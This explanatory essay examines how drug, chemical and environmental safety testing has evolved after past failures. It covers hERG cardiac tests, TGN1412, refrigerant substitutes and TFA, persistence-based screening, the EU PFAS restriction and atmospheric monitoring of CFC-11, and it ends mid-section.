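Terfenadine was a popular allergy drug, sold in the United States as Seldane. The liver normally turns it into a harmless product so quickly that little of the drug reaches the heart. Some antibiotics and antifungal drugs block the liver enzyme responsible, and in patients who took both, terfenadine built up in the blood. Regulators began to focus on the problem in the 1990s, after otherwise healthy people died, according to *Update on ICH E14/S7B Cardiac Safety Regulations*. Between 1997 and 2001, at least four drugs left the market for the same reason, including terfenadine, a heartburn drug, an antibiotic and another allergy drug, according to *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR*.

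All four block the hERG channel, a pore in the membrane of heart muscle cells. After each beat, potassium ions flow out through these pores and return the cell to its resting voltage. A drug that blocks them slows this recovery, which appears on a heart tracing as a longer QT interval, the time from the start of the heart's electrical signal to the end of its recovery. The heart can then go into torsades de pointes, a fast, twisting rhythm that may be fatal.

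The laboratory test has four steps:

1. A technician takes cells from a line that biologists have engineered to make human hERG channels.
2. The technician seals a fine glass pipette against a cell, holds the cell at a set voltage and measures the current through the channels.
3. The technician adds the drug at increasing concentrations and finds the one that halves the current.
4. The company divides that concentration by the highest concentration of free drug expected in a patient's blood. The result is the safety margin.

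Suppose a drug halves the current at 3,000 nanomoles per litre and its concentration in patients' blood reaches 50. The margin is 60, twice the minimum under a common rule of thumb. If another medicine raised the blood level tenfold, as can happen with a drug like terfenadine, the margin would fall to 6. The test therefore depends on an accurate estimate of how much of the drug patients' blood will contain.

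International guidelines have recommended this test since 2005, along with measurements of the QT interval in animals and people. *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR* reports that from then until at least 2021, no new drug was withdrawn for delaying the heart's recovery. The painkiller propoxyphene, which about 10 million Americans were using, was withdrawn for this reason in 2010, according to *Computational cardiology and risk stratification for sudden cardiac death*, but it had been on sale since 1957, long before the guidelines. The comparison with the four earlier withdrawals is good evidence that the new tests worked, although doctors also became more careful about drug combinations in the same period.

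The hERG test also flags some safe drugs. Verapamil, a blood pressure drug, blocks hERG, but it also blocks the channels through which calcium enters the cell, and the two effects offset each other. The review *Assessing Drug-Induced Mitochondrial Toxicity in Cardiomyocytes* states that companies mistakenly dropped nearly 60 percent of promising compounds because of the guidelines. That figure is hard to believe as a measurement, since nobody learns whether a dropped compound would have harmed patients. But the problem itself is well established, and *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology* also describes the test as highly sensitive but not very specific. An international project has worked since 2013 on tests that cover several heart channels at once, and revised guidelines let companies combine hERG results with other evidence.

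Each added test makes it more likely that a harmless product will be wrongly flagged. If each of 20 independent tests wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless products, the chance that a harmless product passes them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Regulators who add a test after every surprise must eventually either make each test less sensitive, so that it misses more harms, or reject many useful products.

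### TGN1412 passed its tests in monkeys

On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men in a London hospital received the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that TeGenero was developing for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The antibody activated T cells, a type of immune cell, through a protein on their surface called CD28. Within minutes the men began to react as their T cells released large amounts of cytokines, signalling proteins that drive inflammation, into their blood. All six needed intensive care within 16 hours. They survived, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, but some had permanent injuries.

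Macaque monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times higher, and biologists needed about six years to work out why. The human cells that reacted most were memory T cells, which the body forms after infections. Macaque T cells lose CD28 as they become memory cells, and laboratory rodents live in such clean conditions that they form hardly any memory T cells, as *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* explains. The antibody's other end also has to attach to a second cell to produce the full effect, and *Living in LALA land* suggests that investigators underestimated this.

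The monkeys had released small amounts of cytokines, and *TGN1412*, a review of the trial, argues that this should have prompted more caution and more tests on human cells. European regulators issued new guidance in 2007. For high-risk drugs, companies now base the first dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in humans, rather than on a fraction of the dose that animals tolerate. They also treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the others.

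More than 40 years after thalidomide, the cause was again a difference between species. The rule requiring reproductive studies in two species did not address how a monkey's immune system might differ from a human's, and nobody had drawn the broader lesson that animals may lack a drug's target. In January 2016, in another first trial in humans, in Rennes, France, one volunteer died and others suffered brain injuries after taking BIA 10-2474, an experimental drug that the company Bial had tested in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. The drug did not cause a cytokine storm, so the cell test that regulators had added after TGN1412 would not have helped. The volunteers fell ill after several days of repeated doses, and in 2017 regulators extended their guidance to cover how investigators raise doses during a trial.

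### Three generations of substitutes for CFCs

Chemists have replaced refrigerants several times, fixing one known fault at a time. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) replaced CFCs, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced HCFCs, and hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) are now replacing HFCs (Holland, Adam and colleagues, 2026, *TFA Generation and Deposition over Europe*). Some products skipped a step. Car air conditioners, for example, went straight from CFC-12 to HFC-134a.

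The table compares one gas from each generation. Ozone-depletion potential is how much ozone a kilogram of the gas destroys, relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. Warming potential is how much warming a kilogram causes over 100 years, relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The ozone figures come from the Montreal Protocol and the warming figures from the UN climate panel's 2021 assessment. Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) is a very stable breakdown product.

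| Gas | Ozone-depletion potential | Warming potential | Atmospheric lifetime | Share that becomes TFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 12,500 | About 100 years | None |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,960 | About 12 years | None |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,530 | About 14 years | 7–20% |
| HFO-1234yf | 0 | Less than 1 | About 12 days | About 100% |

HCFCs contain hydrogen, so most of them break down before their chlorine can reach the stratosphere. Some of the chlorine still gets there, and governments agreed to phase out HCFCs as well. HFCs contain no chlorine, but they are strong greenhouse gases, and the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol limits them. HFOs have a double bond between two carbon atoms. Hydroxyl reacts with this bond within days, so the gas has almost no time to warm the planet. In HFO-1234yf, the double bond sits next to a carbon atom with three fluorine atoms. That group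 stays intact and ends up in TFA, which rain washes into soil and water, where it hardly breaks down.

A molecule of HFO-1234yf weighs almost exactly as much as one of TFA, so a kilogram of the gas produces about a kilogram of the acid. A kilogram of the older gas, HFC-134a, produces between 80 and 220 grams. Holland and colleagues estimate that the world emitted 22 times as much HFC-134a as HFO-1234yf in 2023, but in their model HFC-134a produces 18,900 to 53,900 tonnes of TFA a year and HFO-1234yf produces 11,100, between a fifth and three-fifths as much. (They give the range as 26 to 75 percent, which does not match these amounts.) Because HFO-1234yf breaks down close to where it leaks, it deposits up to 3.6 times as much TFA on parts of Europe as HFC-134a does, even under the assumption least favourable to this conclusion.

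Chemists foresaw these later faults, unlike ozone loss. They knew that HFCs were greenhouse gases when companies adopted them, and the estimate that 7 to 20 percent of HFC-134a becomes TFA dates from 1996. People had measured both effects and judged them smaller than the problem they were trying to solve. So far that judgement looks right, since the series of replacements has removed nearly all the ozone loss and warming per kilogram. But each time, people compared the new gas with its predecessor mainly on the predecessor's worst fault.

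HFOs may cause another problem, because some of them form a little HFC-23 as they break down. Neale, Hylander and colleagues (2025) give that gas a warming potential of 14,700 in *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone, ultraviolet radiation*.

### How dangerous is trifluoroacetic acid?

In January 2021, companies that sell TFA-forming chemicals told European authorities that a new study had found malformed fetuses in rabbits. In the main study, fetuses had folded retinas in no litters at 60 milligrams per kilogram a day, two of 28 at 250, and nine of 28 at 750. Another study found eye malformations at 180, its lowest dose. Investigators did not conclude that TFA malformed rat fetuses, but the highest dose they gave rats was 150 milligrams, so the studies don't show whether rats are resistant. Companies test rabbits as well as rats largely because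 of thalidomide, so in this case an added test revealed a new harm.

In June 2026 a committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) unanimously recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction, according to ISPRA's *RAC-77* (2026). The committee also recommended classifying TFA as very persistent and very mobile in the environment. The opinion has no legal force until the European Commission acts on it, as Food Packaging Forum's *ECHA committee recommends stricter hazard classification of forever chemical TFA* (2026) points out.

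The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) lowered its limit for daily intake the following month. Cavelier, Coja and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Report on consumer health‐based guidance values for trifluoroacetic acid*, based the new limit on a fall in thyroid hormone in rats, a hormonal endpoint that older studies often left out. They started from a dose of 8.6 milligrams per kilogram a day and divided it by 100 for differences between species and among people. They divided it again by 5, because nobody had run a lifetime cancer study or tested whether early exposure weakens the immune system. The rats had eaten the sodium salt, which is heavier than the acid, so the result must also be converted:

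8.6 ÷ 100 ÷ 5 × (114 ÷ 136) ≈ 0.014 milligrams per kilogram a day

The old limit was 0.05, but it was expressed as the amount of the salt. Converted in the same way as the new limit, it is 0.042, so EFSA cut the limit to about a third of its old value. Nobody had submitted a dedicated neurotoxicity study either, although thyroid hormone matters for the developing brain. The EFSA group judged that the margin would cover that risk too.

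Current exposure is far below the limit, which for a 60-kilogram adult is 0.84 milligrams a day. Two litres of water at the European Union's limit for all PFAS together, including TFA, would supply 0.001 milligrams, although food adds more. People excrete half of the TFA they take in within two or three days. Germany's risk assessment institute, the BfR, therefore expects no health effects at the levels now known in food and water (*FAQ TFA*). This is compatible with its support for the hazard classification, which describes what TFA can do at high doses. Neale and colleagues, writing for the UN Environment Programme, also judge the risk minimal at current concentrations.

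Critics are more concerned about future levels, because TFA is accumulating and there is no practical way to remove it from the world's water. Pesticide Action Network Europe, a campaign group, calls it a "planetary" threat in Terra Daily's *EU agency says 'forever chemical' TFA toxic for human reproduction*. Levels would have to rise a great deal for people to approach the EFSA limit through drinking water, but that limit is based on an incomplete set of studies and may be lowered again after more TFA has accumulated.

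ECHA is also evaluating a proposal to restrict all PFAS, including HFO-1234yf. Its risk committee adopted an opinion in March 2026 (de la Flor Tejero, 2026, *ECHAs update on the REACH restriction on PFAS*), and a final ECHA opinion is due by the end of the year (Climate Control News, 2026, *Chemours calls for F-Gas extension*). The same Climate Control News article reports that Chemours, a chemical company, supports carmakers' request for more time to change refrigerants.

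### Can a battery become complete?

These cases support the complaint that a test battery is a list of past failures. Regulators added the hERG test after terfenadine and the cell tests after TGN1412, and neither addition would have revealed the harm that prompted the other. But many tests are much less specific. Investigators can give a substance to animals and record deaths, growth, organ weights and damaged tissue without knowing what harm to look for. A simple feeding study would have shown that the solvent in elixir sulfanilamide was poisonous. Nobody had predicted that TFA would damage the eyes of rabbit fetuses, but investigators found the damage because they examined the whole fetus.

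Harry Olson and colleagues produced the best-known estimate of how well broad tests work. In 2000 they looked at 150 compounds that had harmed people in clinical trials and found that animal studies had shown a similar effect for 71 percent of the harms. That is a good record for tests that don't require anyone to name the harm in advance, but they still missed more than a quarter of the harms. The estimate also does not measure how often animals react to compounds that are safe for people.

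Drugs may also commonly fail in a limited number of ways. *Human Engineered Heart Tissue Models for Disease Modeling and Drug Discovery* reports that more than 400 medicines have left the market since the 1950s, mostly because they damaged the heart and blood vessels, the liver or the nervous system. If the same organs keep being harmed, a set of tests that covers them should miss fewer and fewer harms. However, an organ can fail in several ways, and researchers may still be finding new ones even if they already know nearly all the vulnerable organs. The diet drug fenfluramine, withdrawn in 1997, damaged heart valves, and the painkiller rofecoxib, withdrawn in 2004, caused heart attacks. A hERG test would not have revealed either problem.

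Both replies apply only to harm inside the body, and so not to the damage that CFCs did to the ozone layer.

Recent changes to the rules on animal testing make the choice between broad and specific tests more urgent. In December 2022 the US Congress amended the 1938 drug law to let companies use cell tests, computer models and other methods in place of animals. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years, starting with antibodies like TGN1412. The change makes sense for such drugs because human cells have the right target, while monkey cells may not. Human stem cells also react to thalidomide, which mice tolerate.

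TFA is a harder case because tests on cells did not predict the malformed eyes seen in rabbits. It had no clear effect on developing cells in a standard stem cell test, and its sodium salt did not noticeably change human stem cells as they turned into heart, liver and nerve cells. Perhaps the rabbit results do not apply to human fetuses, or perhaps the damage depends on something that happens only in a whole fetus. If it does, regulators who replace animal tests with cell tests will need to know more precisely which effects to look for.

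## Can a chemical be screened without knowing what harm it might do?

In hazard-agnostic screening, regulators judge a chemical by how long it lasts, how far it spreads and how much of it industry releases, without naming any harm it might do. Some AI laws similarly single out models by the amount of computing used to train them.

The argument for screening this way is that a substance that lasts for decades, moves with air or water and escapes by the hundreds of thousands of tonnes will eventually reach almost every organism and every part of the environment, including those that no laboratory has tested. If it turns out to be harmful, people will probably find out only after it has spread everywhere, and they will have no quick way to remove it. Safety tests of CFC-12 did not measure at least two of its effects, ozone loss and warming. Veerabhadran Ramanathan showed in 1975 that CFCs are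 powerful greenhouse gases. It is possible to predict that the gas will build up without foreseeing either effect.

### How fast a long-lived gas builds up

Suppose that industry emits E tonnes of a gas a year and that the gas has an atmospheric lifetime of τ years. If M is the amount in the air, natural processes remove it at a rate of M/τ a year:

dM/dt = E − M/τ

M stops growing when removal equals emission, which happens at M = Eτ. Until then, the gap between M and Eτ shrinks at a rate of 1/τ a year, so after t years it is e^(−t/τ) of its original size. If the air contained none of the gas at the start, the original gap was Eτ, and so:

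M(t) = Eτ(1 − e^(−t/τ))

For CFC-12, take E = 400,000 tonnes a year, roughly the world's emissions in the late 1970s, and τ = 102 years. After 20 years:

400,000 × 102 × (1 − e^(−20/102)) ≈ 7.3 million tonnes

Industry has released 8 million tonnes of CFC-12 by then, and 91 percent of it is still in the air. One part per trillion of CFC-12 in the whole atmosphere weighs about 21,400 tonnes, so the concentration is about 340 parts per trillion. If emissions never changed, the concentration would level off at about 1,900 parts per trillion, but it would take more than two centuries to get nine-tenths of the way there.

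If emissions stop after those 20 years, the concentration falls in proportion to e^(−t/τ), to 280 parts per trillion after 20 years, 210 after 50 and 130 after a century. The actual decline has been slower. CFC-12 peaked at about 545 parts per trillion in the early 2000s and was still around 490 two decades later. Without emissions it would have fallen to about 450, but old refrigerators and foams kept leaking it.

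A long lifetime also means that most of the exposure comes after emissions stop. One way to measure total exposure is to multiply the tonnes in the air by the years they spend there. In the example, CFC-12 causes 75 million tonne-years of exposure during the 20 years of emissions and 741 million afterwards. Methyl chloride, one of the refrigerants it replaced, lasts about a year. The same emissions of methyl chloride would cause 7.6 million tonne-years during the 20 years and 0.4 million afterwards.

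### The legal criteria

Several laws set thresholds for persistence and spread. The most important treaty is the Stockholm Convention of 2001, which covers persistent organic pollutants such as DDT and PCBs. When a government proposes a chemical for the treaty, a scientific committee first checks it against the criteria in Annex D. The European Union has its own classes for chemicals that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) or very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB). In 2023 it added classes for chemicals that are persistent, mobile and toxic (PMT) or very persistent and very mobile (vPvM).

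Persistence is expressed as a half-life, the time it takes half of the substance to break down. The usual measure of bioaccumulation is the bioconcentration factor (BCF), the concentration in a fish divided by the concentration in the water around it. If nobody has measured the BCF, the Stockholm committee can use Kow, which compares how readily a substance dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, with how readily it dissolves in water. Mobility depends on Koc, which compares how much of a substance sticks to the organic matter in soil with how much stays in the water. The lower the Koc, the more easily the substance washes into groundwater.

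| Criteria | Half-life longer than | Other property | Evidence of toxicity required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, Annex D | 2 months in water, or 6 months in soil or sediment | BCF over 5,000 or log Kow over 5, and long-range transport (for example, a half-life in air over 2 days) | Yes |
| EU, PBT | 40 days in fresh water, 60 in seawater, 120 in soil or freshwater sediment, or 180 in marine sediment | BCF over 2,000 | Yes |
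| EU, vPvB | 60 days in water, or 180 in soil or sediment | BCF over 5,000 | No |
| EU, PMT | As for PBT | Log Koc below 3 | Yes |
| EU, vPvM | As for vPvB | Log Koc below 2 | No |

Only the vPvB (very persistent and very prone to build up in living things) and vPvM (very persistent and very mobile) criteria require no evidence of harm. The Stockholm committee needs some evidence of possible damage, although the treaty lets it proceed without full scientific certainty. In 2008 the EU used vPvB alone to list musk xylene, a synthetic fragrance, as a substance of very high concern, and since August 2014 companies have needed a permit to use it.

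These thresholds also reflect past surprises. DDT and PCBs dissolve in fat, so regulators chose measures that detect fat-soluble substances. PFOS, the compound that 3M's chemist recognised in human blood, binds to proteins instead. Its BCF in bluegill sunfish is about 2,800, well below the Stockholm threshold, yet it reaches high levels in polar bears. Annex D lets the committee consider such evidence, and governments added PFOS to the treaty in 2009. The mobility classes came later, after chemists found persistent substances in drinking water that hardly accumulate in fish, such as TFA, the breakdown product of some newer refrigerants.

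### The proposal to act on persistence alone

In 2019 Ian Cousins and colleagues proposed dropping the requirements for bioaccumulation and toxicity. Their article *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?* calls this the "P-sufficient" approach. They modelled chemicals with very different properties and found that if a chemical is persistent enough, continuous release makes contamination keep growing, wherever in the environment the chemical ends up. As concentrations rise, they become more likely to reach a level that causes some effect, known or unknown. Their three historical examples, CFCs, PCBs and PFAS, differ in almost everything except persistence, and in each case people discovered serious effects after decades of use.

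A related line of research concerns chemicals that could disrupt the whole planet. MacLeod, Breitholtz and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying chemicals that are planetary boundary threats*, set out three conditions that such a chemical must meet at the same time:

1. It disrupts a vital process of the Earth system in a way that nobody knows about.
2. Nobody discovers the disruption until it is a global problem.
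3. The disruption is not readily reversible.

CFCs came close to meeting all three conditions. MacLeod and colleagues then worked out what kinds of chemicals could meet each one. For example, a gas that spreads evenly around the world can escape notice because no unpolluted region remains for comparison. They called these descriptions profiles and found that screeners could apply some of them to chemicals already on the market. They found the unknown effect itself the hardest condition to screen for. They recommended looking for chemicals with the relevant kind of exposure, and separately monitoring the Earth's vital processes for unexplained changes.

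Researchers have used exposure profiles to screen thousands of chemicals. Reppas-Chrysovitsinos, Sobek and MacLeod (2017), in *In Silico Screening-Level Prioritization of 8468 Chemicals Produced in OECD Countries*, ranked chemicals by their potential to become airborne or waterborne persistent contaminants, as well as by the older criteria. They worked "in silico", using computer models to estimate each chemical's properties from its molecular structure, because nobody has measured the half-lives of most chemicals. Such estimates can be far off for any one chemical, but there is some evidence that the method works. After a similar earlier screening, Michael McLachlan and colleagues looked for highly ranked chemicals that nobody had reported in the environment, and in 2014 they reported finding a few of them in air and sediment near Stockholm. The findings confirmed predictions of exposure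 but did not show whether the chemicals were harmful.

### Is there a safe limit for all chemicals together?

Thresholds for single substances do not limit total chemical pollution. In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed nine planetary boundaries, limits within which humanity can operate safely. They included one for chemical pollution but did not define it. Persson, Breitholtz and colleagues (2013) argued in *Confronting Unknown Planetary Boundary Threats from Chemical Pollution* that chemical pollution has many boundaries rather than one, and that most are still unknown. Ozone depletion already had its own boundary because by then chemists knew the effect and could quantify it.

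The category later became "novel entities", which also includes plastics and radioactive waste. In 2022 Linn Persson and a larger group concluded in *Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* that humanity had crossed this boundary. They had no measured level of pollution at which the Earth system changes, and argued instead that companies produce and release new substances faster than governments can assess and monitor them. This is a reasonable warning sign, but it measures regulators' capacity rather than the state of the planet, so a government could in principle move back within the boundary by hiring more assessors. It also doesn't show which chemicals a regulator should restrict.

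Diamond, de Wit and colleagues (2015) explained in *Exploring the planetary boundary for chemical pollution* why such a boundary is hard to quantify. There are too many chemicals, mixtures, species and effects to add up on one scale, and societies disagree about how much pollution is acceptable. SEI, a research institute in Stockholm, pointed out that nobody was analysing chemical pollution in aggregate at the global level. Diamond and colleagues were trying to fill that gap, which still matters because regulators assess chemicals mostly one at a time.

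### Would these rules have caught CFCs and lead?

CFC-12 would have failed any test of persistence but passed most of the legal criteria. Its half-life in air is about 71 years, nearly 13,000 times the two-day threshold in Annex D. But Annex D counts a long half-life in air only as a sign that a chemical travels far, and a chemical must also accumulate in living things. CFC-12 accumulates little, since its log Kow is about 2.2 and animals breathe it out within an hour. In 1930 there was also no evidence that it harmed the environment. It would probably have qualified as vPvM, because it hardly reacts with water and does not stick to soil, but the EU created that class to protect drinking water, which is unrelated to the harm CFC-12 did.

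Lead is harder to classify. It is an element, so it never breaks down, and in the formula its lifetime in the environment as a whole is effectively infinite. The total released therefore grows as M = Et. But regulators wrote the criteria for organic chemicals. The EU criteria do cover tetraethyl lead, an organic compound in which carbon is bonded to a metal. However, most of it burns in the engine and the rest breaks down in sunlit air within hours or days, leaving inorganic lead, which the EU criteria exclude. The EU lists tetraethyl lead as a substance of very high concern because of a named hazard, toxicity to reproduction.

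Regulators could not simply extend the persistence rule to elements, because iron and calcium never break down either. It would be more useful to compare how much of an element people release with how much natural processes move. By Joseph Aub's 1925 estimate, American cars alone would have released five times as much lead as Clair Patterson later thought natural processes moved worldwide. A rule against exceeding the natural flow would have stopped leaded gasoline without any evidence about children's IQ. But nobody knew the natural flow in 1925, and laboratory contamination would have made it look much larger than it was.

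| Rule | CFC-12 | Lead from gasoline |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, Annex D | Missed: hardly bioaccumulates | Missed: not an organic chemical |
| EU, vPvB | Missed: hardly bioaccumulates | Missed: inorganic lead is excluded |
| EU, vPvM | Probably caught | Missed: inorganic lead is excluded |
| Persistence alone | Caught | Caught only if the rule covers elements, along with every other metal |
| Release compared with natural flow | Caught: no natural source | Caught, if anyone had known the natural flow |

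The planetary boundary for novel entities covers lead because the category includes heavy metals, as Krieger notes in an explainer for the German research network Helmholtz Klima. But screening without knowing the potential harm was less necessary for lead than for CFCs. People already knew lead was a cumulative poison, so a rule against dispersing known cumulative poisons would have been enough.

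### Objections to acting without evidence of harm

The most obvious objection to screening chemicals for persistence is that a persistent substance is not necessarily harmful. Gold and sand last practically forever and are safe to handle. People often want a material because it is durable, for instance in an artificial blood vessel. Some persistent synthetic chemicals may never hurt anyone.

This is true, but a regulator also has to consider how much harm a mistake would do. In the example above, the same emissions produced about 100 times as much total exposure with CFC-12 as with methyl chloride. If harm is proportional to exposure, a regulator who would accept a 1 percent chance of a hidden effect from the short-lived gas should accept only about a 0.01 percent chance of an equally potent effect from the long-lived one. It is hard to be that confident about any new substance. Sulfur hexafluoride,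 an insulating gas in electrical equipment, does not burn and is close to harmless to breathe, but it lasts for around a thousand years and, kilogram for kilogram, warms the planet about 25,000 times as much as carbon dioxide.

A stronger objection is that a strict rule would have kept useful products off the market. If governments had banned CFC-12 in 1930 because of its persistence, families would have kept refrigerators that used sulfur dioxide or methyl chloride for longer, and some people would have died from leaks. The few thousand tonnes of CFC-12 in early refrigerators did not endanger the ozone layer.

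A persistence rule could avoid this problem by limiting releases instead of banning the substance, because in the formula the amount in the air is proportional to E. If industry had used CFC-12 only in sealed circuits and emitted 40,000 tonnes a year instead of 400,000, the concentration after 20 years would have been 34 parts per trillion instead of 340. Such a rule would have allowed CFC-12 in refrigerators but not in spray cans. The Montreal Protocol took a similar approach when it phased out CFCs but exempted uses, such as asthma inhalers, that were essential for health or safety and had no alternative.

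Critics also expect many false alarms. The best-known evidence on this comes from Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), they collected 88 cases that writers or experts had described as regulation of a risk that did not exist, and found only four that deserved the description:

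- **Southern corn leaf blight.** American farmers and officials prepared for the return of a crop disease after the epidemic of 1970, and it did not come back in force.
- **Swine flu.** In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never arrived.
- **Saccharin.** The sweetener caused bladder tumours in rats through a mechanism that does not apply to people.
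- **Food irradiation.** Governments restricted it over fears for consumers' health that later research did not support.

In many of the other cases, the risk was real or scientists had not yet settled the question. In some, governments had never regulated the supposed risk.

The review shows that critics had been careless with their examples, but it does not establish that false alarms are rare. Once a government bans a substance, few people have a reason to go on studying it, so evidence that it was harmless may never emerge. The 88 cases also exclude products that companies abandoned because they expected a ban. Regulators in these cases were responding to a suspected harm. A rule based on persistence alone would cover far more substances, with less evidence against each, so its rate of false alarms could be much higher than 4 in 88.

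Screening can flag a chemical that may not harm the environment, such as siloxane D5, a silicone ingredient of shampoos and deodorants. The Canadian government concluded that D5 threatened the environment, but manufacturers objected, and in 2011 an independent board of scientists found that it did not. The EU listed D5 as very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB) in 2018 and has restricted it in products that people wash off. Both decisions are defensible, because the Canadian board judged whether D5 does damage, while the EU class covers only how long a chemical lasts and how much it accumulates in living things.

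Hazard-agnostic screening also misses some harms. Thalidomide breaks down in the body within hours and diclofenac quickly in sunlit water, so neither would fail a persistence test. Diamond and colleagues add that chemicals that degrade readily can still do serious cumulative damage if people keep releasing them. Screening for persistence mainly protects against chemicals that would remain long after people stopped releasing them, so regulators still need tests for specific harms.

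### The European proposal to restrict PFAS

The EU is considering the largest application of this idea so far. On 13 January 2023 Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed restricting nearly all PFAS as a single group. *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, a summary by the law firm CMS, puts the group at around 14,000 chemicals. The five countries' main reason was persistence, since every PFAS in the proposal either hardly breaks down or turns into another substance that hardly breaks down. They estimated that without a restriction, about 4.4 million tonnes of PFAS would enter the European environment over 30 years.

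Even this broad rule would not cover CFC-12. The countries justified the proposal by the chemicals' persistence, but it defines a PFAS by chemical structure. The molecule must contain a carbon atom with two or three fluorine atoms and no chlorine or hydrogen attached to it. The only carbon atom in CFC-12 has two fluorine atoms attached, but also two chlorine atoms.

The case for treating PFAS as a group is that judging them separately takes too long. Governments added PFOS to the Stockholm Convention in 2009, PFOA in 2019, another PFAS in 2022 and a family of long-chain PFAS acids in 2025. Générations Futures' *PFAS* (2026) reports that the EU has since added that family to its own list of persistent organic pollutants. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) concludes that the EU was among the first to act against harmful PFAS,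 but that its laws are poorly suited to them and leave many unregulated. It also reports that a third of member states do no checks to enforce the PFAS restrictions already in chemicals law.

The proposal has now passed its scientific evaluation. ECHA's risk committee decided in March 2026 that existing rules do not control the risks well enough. Its committee on costs and benefits adopted a final opinion on 19 November, almost five and a half years after the formal process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The committee supports a broad restriction with exemptions for particular uses. Its chair, María Ottati, had said of the draft opinion that some uses should continue where an immediate ban would do more harm than good (AIHA, 2026).

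The remaining dispute is mostly about these exemptions. Environmental groups want few of them, all with strict time limits, according to EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026), while industry wants more. The committees did not carry out detailed evaluations of eight sectors, including printing, machinery, military equipment and some medical uses, according to slides from ECHA (2026). The European Commission will therefore have less evidence about what a ban would cost in those sectors.

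No general restriction was in force in early December 2026. The Commission plans to propose one early in 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). It will be an amendment to REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, as White & Case's *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* explains, and a committee of member states will then vote on it. Under the original proposal, companies would have 18 months to comply after the restriction took effect, and most exempted uses could continue for a further 5 or 12 years.

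## Can routine monitoring find harms that nobody was looking for?

Two networks of stations measure industrial gases in air far from the factories that release them. Since 2018, scientists have used the networks' records to investigate three kinds of emissions that companies and governments had failed to report or had badly underestimated. All three involve gases that the stations were already measuring. Substances that nobody measures are harder to find, and scientists have found them mostly by using stored samples and instruments that record more than a few chosen substances.

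All of this is background monitoring, which means routinely measuring far from sources or across a whole population, and continuing whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The ozone record at Halley Bay and the American blood lead survey are earlier examples.

### How the stations measure a gas

One network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), goes back to 1978. Scientists first used its data to work out how long CFC-11 and CFC-12 last in the air. *Global emissions and abundances of chemically and radiatively important trace gases* (Western, Rigby and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network works now. Its global estimates cover 42 gases and rely on seven stations, from Svalbard in the Arctic to Cape Grim in Tasmania. Every few hours, instruments at each station take in air, separate the gases and measure them. Five of the stations still measure CFC-11 with Lovelock's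 electron capture detector.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs the other network. About once a week, when the wind blows from a clean direction, staff at 12 remote sites fill a pair of flasks with air and send them to a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. Six of the sites also have automatic instruments. NOAA calibrates its two main types of instrument separately, so if one drifted, their results would no longer match.

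Even at a remote station, the air sometimes carries pollution from a city or factory. AGAGE uses a program to remove the readings affected by this pollution. For each day, the program fits a smooth curve to the lowest daily readings over the surrounding 121 days and discards readings that lie too far above the curve. The average of a month's remaining readings is the station's baseline for that month.

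### From concentration to emissions

To estimate yearly emissions (E) from the amount in the air (M) and the atmospheric lifetime (τ), scientists rearrange the formula for how a long-lived gas builds up:

E = dM/dt + M/τ

Between 2002 and 2012 the air contained an average of about 247 parts per trillion of CFC-11. If its lifetime is 57.5 years, natural processes removed 247 ÷ 57.5, or about 4.3 parts per trillion, each year. But the concentration fell by only 2.1 a year, so new emissions must have replaced the other 2.2. One part per trillion of CFC-11 in the whole atmosphere weighs about 24,300 tonnes, so emissions were about 53,000 tonnes a year.

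The same calculation with a lifetime of 52 years instead of 57.5 gives about 64,000 tonnes. Changes in emissions over time are much more certain than their level, because an error in the lifetime shifts the estimates for earlier and later years by nearly the same amount.

Scientists divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air moves between them. AGAGE's model has 12 boxes, in four bands of latitude and three layers of height. Scientists can use the model to estimate how much of a gas the world emits, but not which country emits it. To locate a source, they need a station close enough to catch its plumes, the polluted readings that the baseline calculation excludes, and a weather model that calculates where the air came from. If the concentration of a gas is high whenever the wind has crossed a particular region and normal at other times, the source is probably there.

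### CFC-11 from factories that should not have existed

Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006, and the treaty banned it for nearly all uses from 2010. The main remaining source should have been old insulating foam, which leaks less as it runs out of gas, so the concentration in the air should have fallen faster and faster. But by 2015–2017 it was falling by only 1.0 part per trillion a year, half as fast as before 2012. In 2018 Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, from 54,000 to 67,000.

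The slower decline could have had an innocent cause. CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, so a change in how air circulates there can also slow its removal. Two other observations pointed to new emissions:

- **The difference between the hemispheres.** Most CFC-11 comes from the north, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator. The northern excess grew by half after 2012. In the team's simulations, changes in the winds did not produce such a rise unless emissions also increased.
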